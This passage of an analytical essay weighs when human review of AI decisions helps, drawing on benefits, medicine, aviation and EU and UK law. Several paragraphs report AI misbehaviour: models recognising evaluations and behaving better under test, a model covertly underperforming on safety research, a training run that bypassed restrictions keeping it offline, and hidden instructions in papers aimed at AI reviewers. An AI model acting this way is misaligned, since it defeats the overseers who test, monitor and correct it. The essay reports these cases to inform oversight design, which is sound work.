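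Perceived legitimacy is poor evidence that a review is worthwhile. A hospital that advertises that doctors review its AI's decisions should also publish how often the doctors change the AI's answer and how often those changes are right. If patients still prefer the reviewed service after seeing those figures, their preference deserves much more weight.

### Human review on request

*Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. An organisation could let its system decide and offer a human review to anyone who objects. The reviewer would listen, consider facts the system lacked and be able to show mercy where the rules allow it, while people satisfied with the decision would keep the more accurate system's answer. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats the option to appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard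 for AI in courts. Some laws already give people a right to contest automated decisions.

For benefits, this answers most of the argument for a human decision. Taylor would have had a way to object, and the agency could have processed everyone else's claims without delay. Reviewers would also start with a specific objection, such as mistaken identity, which is easier to check than a file with nothing obviously wrong.

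But appeals can make decisions less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives a hypothetical case in which most appeals against school grades come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low marks. If human reviewers give in to some of these appeals, more grades will be wrong. The article concludes that review should also examine how well the system performs overall. An appeals office can help by looking for patterns in complaints, but it will hear almost nothing about mistakes in people's favour, because hardly anyone appeals against a grade that is too high.

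The right to ask is also of little use to someone who doesn't know that a machine decided, doesn't know why, or can't wait for an answer. The reviewer needs the power and time to change the result. People with less education or poor health may be least likely to appeal, which would bring back the uneven attention that worries Binns. An agency can reduce this problem by explaining each refusal, offering free help and accepting appeals by phone.

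A court should automatically give a hearing to every defendant whom a system recommends detaining, rather than wait for a request. Nearly all of them would ask for a judge, and the few who didn't might be the ones who understood the process least.

When a diagnostic system wrongly reports that a patient is healthy, she has no reason to ask for a review until she gets worse. A clinic should still let her see a doctor if she wants to, but it can't rely on patients' objections to reveal the cases its system misses.

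## Failures that an accuracy figure does not show

If patients can't tell when a diagnostic system has missed something, the clinic needs another way to find out. The safety argument for human review is that a reviewer might notice. A test measures how often a system is right under test conditions, which may differ from those in daily use. On this view, the clinic accepts that its reviewers will change some right answers to wrong ones every year, in exchange for protection if the system goes badly wrong in a way nobody tested for.

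In the best-known example, a Soviet satellite system reported on September 26, 1983, that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors it was a false alarm. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also distrusted the system because it was new. A reviewer who has spent years approving a good system's answers may have no such reason to doubt it and no second source of evidence.

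### Conditions that change after the test

In early 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital was using software that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 then filled the wards with patients whose fevers had a different cause. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's AI committee switched the software off that April because of false alerts. Any earlier test results would still have been correct for the earlier patients, but they would not have shown how the software performed on the new ones.

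Clinicians would easily notice a flood of false alerts. If the pandemic had instead made the software miss more cases of sepsis, they would have seen fewer alerts, which they could have mistaken for a week with fewer cases. Smaller changes, such as a new scanner or a laboratory that reports results in different units, can also make a system worse without making any single case look odd.

### The same mistake in every case

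Errors are *correlated* when one makes others more likely. Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide 1,000 benefit claims a year, and one of them misreads a rule. At most 1,000 claims go wrong, and someone may notice that this caseworker's decisions differ from everyone else's. If one system decides all 100,000 claims and misapplies the rule, every claim affected by the rule goes wrong, and there are no colleagues' decisions to compare the system's with.

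Australia's Robodebt program, which averaged people's yearly income to identify welfare overpayments, had a fault that an accuracy figure does not show. Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year. The automated program raised that to about 20,000 a week, and the government eventually agreed to refund some 470,000 debts.

Correlated errors can do more harm than scattered ones, even when the average number of errors is the same. A system with a 1% chance each year of getting all 100,000 claims wrong averages 1,000 errors a year, the same as people who get 1% of claims wrong. But appeals offices and charities can help 1,000 people who have lost their income, not 100,000 at once. However, an organisation that finds a repeated fault can fix it once and trace everyone it affected, while scattered human errors mostly stay hidden. People also make shared mistakes,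 as surgeons did for decades with radical mastectomy.

Adding reviewers helps only if they don't all miss the same fault. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of papers accepted in 2025, after peer review, at two leading computing conferences. About one in 20 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Presumably few reviewers look up references, so a second or third reviewer who doesn't look them up either adds little protection.

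### Rare disasters behind a good average

If a system makes no catastrophic errors in 1,000 test cases, its true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval. (With no errors in n cases, that limit is roughly 3/n.) At that rate, a hospital group that handles 50,000 cases a year would have about 150 catastrophic errors a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the group would need about 300,000 test cases with no such errors.

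Reviewers could fill this gap if they recognised the cases that the system gets badly wrong. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten past intensive-care cases. Without AI, they easily handled some cases on which the algorithm did poorly, as the insurance argument requires. But when they saw the algorithm's most misleading predictions, they became 96% to 120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases. A 100% decline means they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger decline means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

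The nurses did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions, so an average over all cases could look respectable. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and the researchers don't blame laziness. Most participants were students reading old records, so experienced nurses at a bedside might do better.

### People who set out to fool the system

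Accuracy tests mostly use cases from people who weren't trying to fool the system. Someone who wants a loan or a prescription can look for inputs that the system gets wrong. If they find a reliable trick, the system's error rate on their applications could be close to 100%, whatever it was in the test. They can also share the trick with other applicants.

In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to praise the work. A person reading one of these papers would not see the instructions or be influenced by them. But someone who checked only the AI's favourable review might well find it plausible. So human judgment protects against this manipulation mainly when the person looks at the original material.

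Developers have made their models harder to manipulate. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. But several hours is not much of an obstacle to a fraudster who can then use the method thousands of times. Forged documents fool people too, though a trick that works on one caseworker may not work on the next.

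### Systems that may behave differently under test

An X-ray classifier gives the same answer to the same image whether or not it is being tested, but a general-purpose language model can detect clues that a case is artificial, such as a patient whose history is too tidy. In late 2026, developers and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that leading models often suspect they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's own tests of models before their release. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voice this suspicion more often than its other recent ones, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

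Counting a model's remarks about being evaluated can understate how often it detects an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an earlier UK test in which a model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

If a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, the test results may be too flattering. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that this 2025 model generally behaved "unusually well" once it recognised a test. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent cause, that noticing a test made the model's ethical principles more salient. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's latest safety report barely estimates the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. Without an estimate, nobody can correct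 the test results for this effect.

These findings mostly concern whether models follow rules and act honestly. They aren't evidence that any model diagnoses test patients more accurately than real ones. A clinic can avoid much of the problem by scoring the answers its system gives about real patients in daily work.

In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its models had underperformed on some research work without saying so. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's account that researchers noticed the problem first and automated monitors did not flag it as misbehaviour. One researcher's project had stalled for days, then moved quickly with a different model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. This is good evidence for keeping skilled people close to a system, but these researchers worked with the model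 over long periods and could compare it with another one, which is very different from approving finished answers one at a time.

### What the insurance is worth

Suppose an agency makes 2,000 decisions a week, or 100,000 in a 50-week year. Its AI system is right 98% of the time without review and 97.5% with it, so review adds 500 errors a year. Each year there is also a 5% chance of a fault that makes another 40% of the system's answers wrong, adding 800 errors a week. Without reviewers, the agency learns of the fault from complaints after 26 weeks, when the system has already made 20,800 extra errors. Reviewers who report the fault after a week limit the extra errors to 800.

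| Expected errors per year | Ordinary errors | Errors from the fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,000 | 1,040 | 3,040 |
| Review, alarm after one week | 2,500 | 40 | 2,540 |
| Review, no early alarm | 2,500 | 1,040 | 3,540 |

If the reviewers notice the fault, review prevents 500 errors a year on average, even though it makes the system less accurate in every ordinary year. If they don't notice, the agency accepts the lower accuracy in ordinary years for almost no benefit. The reviewers would still correct some of the extra errors individually, but at a correction rate of 10%, that would prevent only about 100 errors a year.

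Let q be the yearly chance of the fault and s the chance that reviewers raise an early alarm. An early alarm prevents 20,000 errors, so review is worth its premium if

q × s × 20,000 > 500

When q is 5%, s has to be above 50%. In the heart-sound trial, only 6 of 48 physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, although by the end it was always wrong. That puts s at 12.5%, which is far too low. But if the agency had eight such reviewers and each noticed independently, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one would notice, which is enough. The agency would then have to take one worried reviewer seriously even if the other seven saw nothing wrong. It should also give reviewers a way to report doubts about the system itself, because an override only records a doubt about one case.

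The estimate of q is the least reliable one here, because nobody has good data on faults that haven't happened. Lowering q from 5% to 2% makes review not worthwhile, even if reviewers are certain to notice the fault. Someone who wants to keep reviewers can always justify them by imagining a more likely or more serious fault. An organisation can measure s, though, by secretly giving reviewers a series of faulty answers and checking whether anyone raises the alarm before the answers reach real people.

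### More decisions at a lower error rate

A lower error rate can also hide a rise in total harm. Naito imagines a review agency that receives three times as many applications because AI has sped up development, while improved screening cuts its error rate in half. If the agency used to approve 40 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 60 out of 3,000, a 50% increase in harmful approvals.

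Naito writes the number of undetected errors as

V × p × (1 − d)

where V is the number of outputs that need review, p is the share with errors and d is the share of those errors that reviewers detect. A rise in V can also lower d, because each reviewer has less time per case. V is already rising in some fields. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the jump to AI drafting. Hiring more reviewers doesn't help for long if their workload keeps compounding. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers buys 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes a cap on how much work enters review.

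Naito acknowledges that the argument has a limited scope. It applies where anyone can submit work, errors do severe harm, nobody can check the answers mechanically, and a person or organisation is accountable for them. It mostly doesn't apply to diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, because cheaper AI doesn't increase the number of sick people. A count of errors also leaves out the benefits of extra decisions. If a clinic uses AI to treat 3,000 patients instead of 1,000 and its errors rise from 40 to 60, another 2,000 people have still received care. The total number of errors matters more when the errors harm people who gain nothing from the extra decisions, such as the neighbours of an unsafe building.

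Requiring a person to read every case also limits how many cases an organisation can process. Robodebt lost that limit when it went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. An organisation can get the same protection by capping the number of decisions directly, without letting anyone override correct ones.

### Safeguards that do not depend on checking each case

Reviewing cases one at a time is a poor way to find most of these failures, because they show up in patterns across cases. A doctor who sees two odd results in a week doesn't know whether 50 colleagues have each seen two as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before release can't be the main means of control either. It recommends putting more weight on staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

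Outcome monitoring means comparing many of a system's answers with what happened later. In a staged release, the organisation starts with a small share of cases and adds more if the results hold up. These safeguards have different gaps:

| Safeguard | What it can catch or contain | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of each case | Answers that are absurd on their face, before anyone acts on them | Plausible errors, slow decline, faults that reviewers also overlook |
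| Outcome monitoring | Changed conditions, repeated faults | Disasters too rare to form a pattern, errors whose outcome nobody learns |
| Staged release | Faults present from the start, differences between test and real use | Later changes, tricks that nobody has tried yet |
| Limit on volume | The damage from any fault or trick | It detects nothing |
| Power to halt | Any failure that someone has detected | Undetected failures, harm already done |

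Monitoring would work well in the worked example, where a weekly expert check of 50 random cases would find about 21 wrong answers instead of the usual one. The agency would learn of the fault as early as it would from alert reviewers, without having reviewers change 500 correct answers to wrong ones each year. The insurance argument is therefore weak wherever experts can quickly establish the right answer. It is stronger for decisions such as bail, where outcomes take months to appear and some can never be observed because the defendant was detained.

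*The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, points out that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. Staff also have to act in time. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.

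OpenAI had a faster warning in September 2026, when a model in training bypassed the restrictions meant to keep it offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI is developing automated shutdown, which could shorten that delay. A hospital that shuts down its system also needs staff who can still do the work unaided.

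Automated monitors have their own weaknesses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AISI, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. This matters most for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and much less for a system that returns a diagnosis that can later be checked against a biopsy.

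Checking each case still makes sense when one error would be catastrophic and irreversible and a competent person could recognise it beforehand. If a surgeon removed the wrong kidney, outcome monitoring would detect it only after the operation. Petrov faced such a case, since nobody could have waited for data on the outcome of a nuclear strike. Fixed limits in the software can stop some of these errors, such as a dose above the safe maximum, but only those that someone anticipated.

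## What the law requires, and where it allows decisions without a human check

The law may require an organisation to check each case even when it would get better results without doing so. Some rules give a person a role in making the decision or overseeing the system. Others let the system decide and give the affected person a right to human intervention. In a few fields, regulators have dropped the human check or told people to follow the system's output. Almost none of these rules require anyone to show that a reviewer improves the decisions.

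### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits as *high-risk*, along with many systems in regulated products such as medical devices. *Article 14* of the Act requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override any answer and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

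Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override any output, but with one exception it doesn't require them to check each one before it takes effect. Oversight must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A benefits agency might well comply if it let a system decide claims, checked a sample of its decisions and could shut it down, although data protection law would also apply.

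Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Another article requires the system itself to be suitably accurate. But the Act does not require anyone to compare the system's original answers with the final ones to see whether reviewers help. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a reviewer had taken a course and had a stop button, even if that reviewer introduced more errors than they corrected.

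Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. The wording of Article 14 stays the same.

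The regulation also leaves two gaps. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's requirements, including Article 14, can be limited for those products. A system on the market before the relevant start date is also exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

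### Two people for a biometric match

The exception concerns systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, is that an incorrect match can have serious consequences. Under the preamble, the system's operator can be one of the two people.

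Suppose that 950 of 1,000 matches are right, and that each of the two checkers accepts 20% of the false matches and rejects 10% of the true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of the false matches, or 2 of the 50. But 19% of the true matches, about 180, will fail to get both approvals. The double check therefore stops 48 false matches but lowers overall accuracy from 95% to about 82%.

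It can still be the right rule, because it reduces total harm if losing a true match does less than about a quarter of the harm of acting on a false one. That seems likely if a false match means stopping an innocent person and a lost match means a guard has to ask for identification. But the assumption of independence is doubtful, since two people comparing the same two photographs may be misled by the same resemblance.

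The requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption could remove the check where it is most valuable.

### A warning about only one kind of mistake

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. The Act has no similar provision about people who reject correct answers. Laux and Ruschemeier tentatively read this as a choice to put human autonomy first and to tolerate human error as long as power doesn't shift to the machine. They warn that developers may respond by designing systems that encourage reviewers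 to override too much. The resulting errors would harm the organisation and the people it decides about.

Warning reviewers about over-reliance could make final decisions much less accurate when the system itself is accurate. Suppose a warning makes the earlier reviewer of a 95% accurate system more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so that they object to 10% of right answers instead of 4%. In 1,000 cases, they would correct 29 errors instead of 20 but overturn 95 right answers instead of 38. The accuracy of the final decisions would fall from 93.2% to 88.4%.

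Article 14 of the EU AI Act can be read as covering wrongful overrides of the AI. Under the article, overseers should understand the system's capacities as well as its limitations, and interpret its output correctly. A wrongful override that harms a patient is also a risk to health, which Article 14 is meant to minimise. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. Such standards could require organisations to measure both reviewers' failures to catch the AI's mistakes and their overrides of its correct outputs.

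Enforcement will be difficult either way. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single bad decision rarely proves the reviewer was biased, and that for some decisions nobody can say what the unbiased answer would have been. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at how long reviewers spent on each case. An organisation that had been scoring its overrides could offer much better evidence.

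### Denials that only a clinician can make

Several US states have written stricter rules for health insurers. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgment. Cigna's doctors signed denials in 1.2 seconds on average, which is hardly enough time to meet either standard.

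These laws let insurers approve claims automatically, so a reviewer can turn a denial into an approval but never the reverse. This limits the harm a mistaken override can do. The insurer pays for care the patient didn't need, which raises premiums and can put the patient through a pointless procedure, but that is usually less bad than withholding treatment from someone who needs it. Human review of denials could therefore be worth having even if the software were more accurate than the doctors.

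California and Arizona regulate how reviewers decide, but neither law requires insurers to measure how often those decisions are right. An insurer could comply if its doctors read every file carefully, even if they upheld most of the wrong denials. The laws do make it harder for an insurer to issue a denial under a doctor's name when the doctor hasn't judged the case.

### A right to human intervention

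Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

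A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. But a German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, and the Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

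Laux and Ruschemeier interpret the ruling to mean that a decision can count as automated even if the person making it has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The skilled reviewer described earlier, who chose the most accurate threshold for overriding a 95% accurate system, would change fewer than 1% of its answers. A bank whose loan officers behaved like this would be drawing strongly on the system, so its decisions would probably count as automated even though the officers were doing their job as well as possible. To avoid that, the bank would need officers who overrode the system more often, and most of the extra overrides would be mistakes. It would do better to accept that its decisions are automated, make sure that an exception applies, and offer human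 intervention to applicants who ask for it.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a wider simplification of digital law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, says the rewrite could have made it easier to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract. The Council, which represents the member states, deleted the proposed rewrite from its first draft. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and Parliament reach a deal.

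The UK has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act replaced the general ban with rules that let an organisation make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so lenders gain much more freedom than hospitals.

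Neither the GDPR nor the UK Act requires the person who intervenes to be more accurate than the system, or requires the organisation to check whether they are. But when people intervene only on request, at least most of the system's answers stay unchanged.

### Diabetic eye screening without a doctor

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes can cause, without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. Early treatment prevents much of the blindness that diabetic retinopathy causes, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations.

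Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. A specialist image-reading centre provided the reference standard, using more detailed images. The system detected 87.2% of the people who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). The researchers had set minimums in advance of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The margin of error for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the true figure could have been below the minimum.

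Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. At these rates, the system misses about 13 of them and wrongly refers about 84 healthy people. A specialist sees everyone it refers and can correct those 84 mistakes. No doctor looks at the 13 missed cases, but those patients should come back for screening in a year. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for that screening to help most of them.

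The trial didn't compare the system with eye specialists examining the same patients, so it didn't show that the system was more accurate than the people who might have checked its results. The FDA didn't need that evidence, because the system mainly had to be good enough to help people who would otherwise have had no examination. That is a good argument for screening in clinics without specialists. It is weaker where a specialist could read every image, because the clinic would need to know whether the specialist's check improved the results.

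The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it properly. The AMA called for this arrangement in a 2019 policy on autonomous AI, before its recent campaign to protect physicians who reject AI advice. The clinic is still responsible for taking usable photographs and screening the right patients. Medicare pays for the test, although US insurance generally has no category for care without a clinician.

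### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah can suspend some of its rules for a limited time so that a company can test an AI service under state supervision. It has used this power for a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, excluding controlled substances. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system acts alone in that class.

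A second pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets a system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the system's decisions after it makes them. After that, they check a weekly sample.

This is a sensible sequence, but the numbers are small. If the first 100 patients include no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for creams, because the short list keeps most mistakes from being dangerous. The same thresholds would be far too low for a drug such as warfarin, because a wrong dose can kill.

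The physicians' approvals are also weak evidence of accuracy, because a physician who sees the system's prescription first may just agree with it. The pilot would provide better evidence if physicians chose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice, and if someone followed up those patients and the rest. This comparison would also show whether the early sign-off had improved anything, which Utah needs to know before extending it to other drugs.

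Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases in which its treatment plans agreed with those of human clinicians 99.2% of the time. Agreement can't show that a system is better than clinicians, because every case in which it corrects them lowers the agreement rate. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing prescriptions. The acne pilot is too new to have produced useful results.

When the renewal pilot began, Whyte of the AMA objected that AI without a physician's input poses serious risks to patients and physicians. A patient who has taken a drug for years may have developed a condition that makes it unsafe, and might not mention it to a chatbot. But many clinics renew prescriptions after little more than a glance at the record, so the pilot should be compared with that practice rather than with a full consultation. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance covering the system's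 decisions, which gives an injured patient someone to claim from even though no individual physician made the decision.

### A licensed company in place of a driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with responsibility more fully than any of the medical arrangements. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if a company, often the manufacturer or software developer, takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Act calls this company the *authorised self-driving entity*. The government can fine the company, order changes, or suspend the vehicle's authorisation. If the company gives false or misleading safety information, it commits a crime, and its senior managers can be guilty too.

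Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. They don't have to watch the road, so the Act doesn't rely on a person monitoring the car, the arrangement that failed in Uber's Tempe crash. They must still stay fit to drive and take over when the car asks, once it has given them enough time. For cars that never need a driver, a licensed operator takes on the remaining duties. An earlier law makes the insurer pay people injured by a self-driving car. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't first have to work out what went wrong with the software.

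The government must set safety principles under which these vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is higher than average human driving, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Fatal crashes are too rare for companies to prove with road tests alone that a car meets the standard, so regulators will also have to rely on simulations, minor incidents and monitoring after release. Special inspectors will investigate crashes to learn from them, without assigning blame. The government aims to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well it will work.

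### Pilots who must follow the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the automatic collision-avoidance system on both planes, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. The controller was working alone at two screens, with part of his own warning system switched off for maintenance, and he didn't know what instructions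 TCAS had given either crew.

German investigators found that the international rules on what pilots should do when a controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) give conflicting instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization clarified them in 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if a controller says something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop trying to direct the aircraft.

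This is the clearest case of a rule that puts a machine's instructions above human judgment because overriding them causes harm. One reason is that TCAS has more recent information about the aircraft's heights than the controller does, but coordination matters more. Even a sound instruction from a controller can cause a collision if the other crew is already following TCAS. Simulations showed that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS.

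Even with the rule, TCAS can be wrong. It should have reversed its advice to the DHL crew once the Russian jet kept descending, and engineers later improved the software to do this more reliably. People can also still be held responsible. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at Skyguide, the controllers' employer, of negligent homicide over how the company had staffed and run the control room that night.

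### What these fields have in common

| Field | Evidence behind the rule | What people still do | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening | Trial in ordinary clinics, with minimums fixed in advance | Examine everyone the system refers | Developer, for diagnostic errors |
| Acne prescriptions in Utah | Physicians' reviews of the first 500 patients | Check a weekly sample | The company, under state supervision |
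| Self-driving cars in the UK | A safety case against careful and competent drivers | Take over when the car asks | Authorised company or licensed operator |
| Collision avoidance | Simulations, long use and a fatal accident | Carry out the instruction unless it is unsafe | Airlines and air traffic services |

In each field, the system does a narrow task under stated conditions, and someone can usually find out afterwards whether it did the task well. People keep a specific role, such as treating the patients the system refers, but they don't have a general power to replace any answer they doubt. An organisation is accountable for the results, and the regulator can withdraw permission.

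Nobody in these fields had to show that AI alone performs better than AI with a reviewer. Aviation came closest to that standard, and only after a collision. Screening and driving relied instead on evidence that the system was safe enough without a check. This standard is more practical because a regulator doesn't have to prove that reviewers are harmful before allowing an organisation to do without them. But it can also mean missing a gain in accuracy, since a system that is safe enough alone might be more accurate with a well-designed check.

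The cases differ in how much harm one error can do. A missed case of retinopathy can often wait a year, and an unsuitable acne cream can be thrown away, but a collision can kill everyone on both aircraft. So the possibility of undoing an error can't justify removing the human check in all of these cases. For collision avoidance, the justification is that a human check is too slow and disrupts the coordination that keeps both aircraft safe.

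### Decisions about rights and punishment

Much of this carries over to ordinary administrative decisions, where an agency can take responsibility for its system and start with a limited range of cases. It can also follow the insurance laws by letting the system grant benefits but sending refusals to a person.

The evidence applies less well to criminal courts, because they can't see how detained defendants would have behaved if released, and the law has no independent standard for how much punishment someone deserves. A company can insure itself against diagnostic errors, and the insurer can pay for an injured patient's treatment, but no payment can give back the months someone spent in jail by mistake. Even excellent predictions don't settle when to show mercy or who has the right to decide.

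The law mostly keeps judges in charge. The preamble to the AI Act says that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* that a judge may consider a COMPAS risk score when sentencing, but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required written warnings about the score's weaknesses. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, these warnings address the risk of trusting AI too much. Judges get no warning that they may be wrong to depart from the score.

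Since 2017, German administrative law has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgment. Other countries could use the same rule. Under it, an authority can calculate a tax bill automatically, but it can't automatically decide whether a family's hardship justifies an exception. Because the rule depends on the kind of decision, greater accuracy alone doesn't expand what a system may decide. The rule can be too cautious, because a system might apply an official's discretion more consistently than the official does. The German rule also doesn't protect people from a simple but wrong rule that leaves no room for judgment, such as Robodebt's averaging of yearly income.

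## How an organisation can choose the amount and kind of review

Even where the law requires human oversight, it often leaves the organisation to decide how many cases people check, which cases those are, and what the reviewers see first. An organisation can make that decision in six steps:

1. Write down what the review is for. It might be fewer errors, a person who answers for the decision, an explanation, a hearing, or an early warning of faults. For each purpose, say what would count as failure.
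2. Score people alone, the AI alone, and the AI with review on the same cases, with everyone working at their normal pace.
3. List the alternatives, including no review of individual cases.
4. For each alternative, estimate how many errors it removes and adds, how bad those errors are, and who suffers from them.
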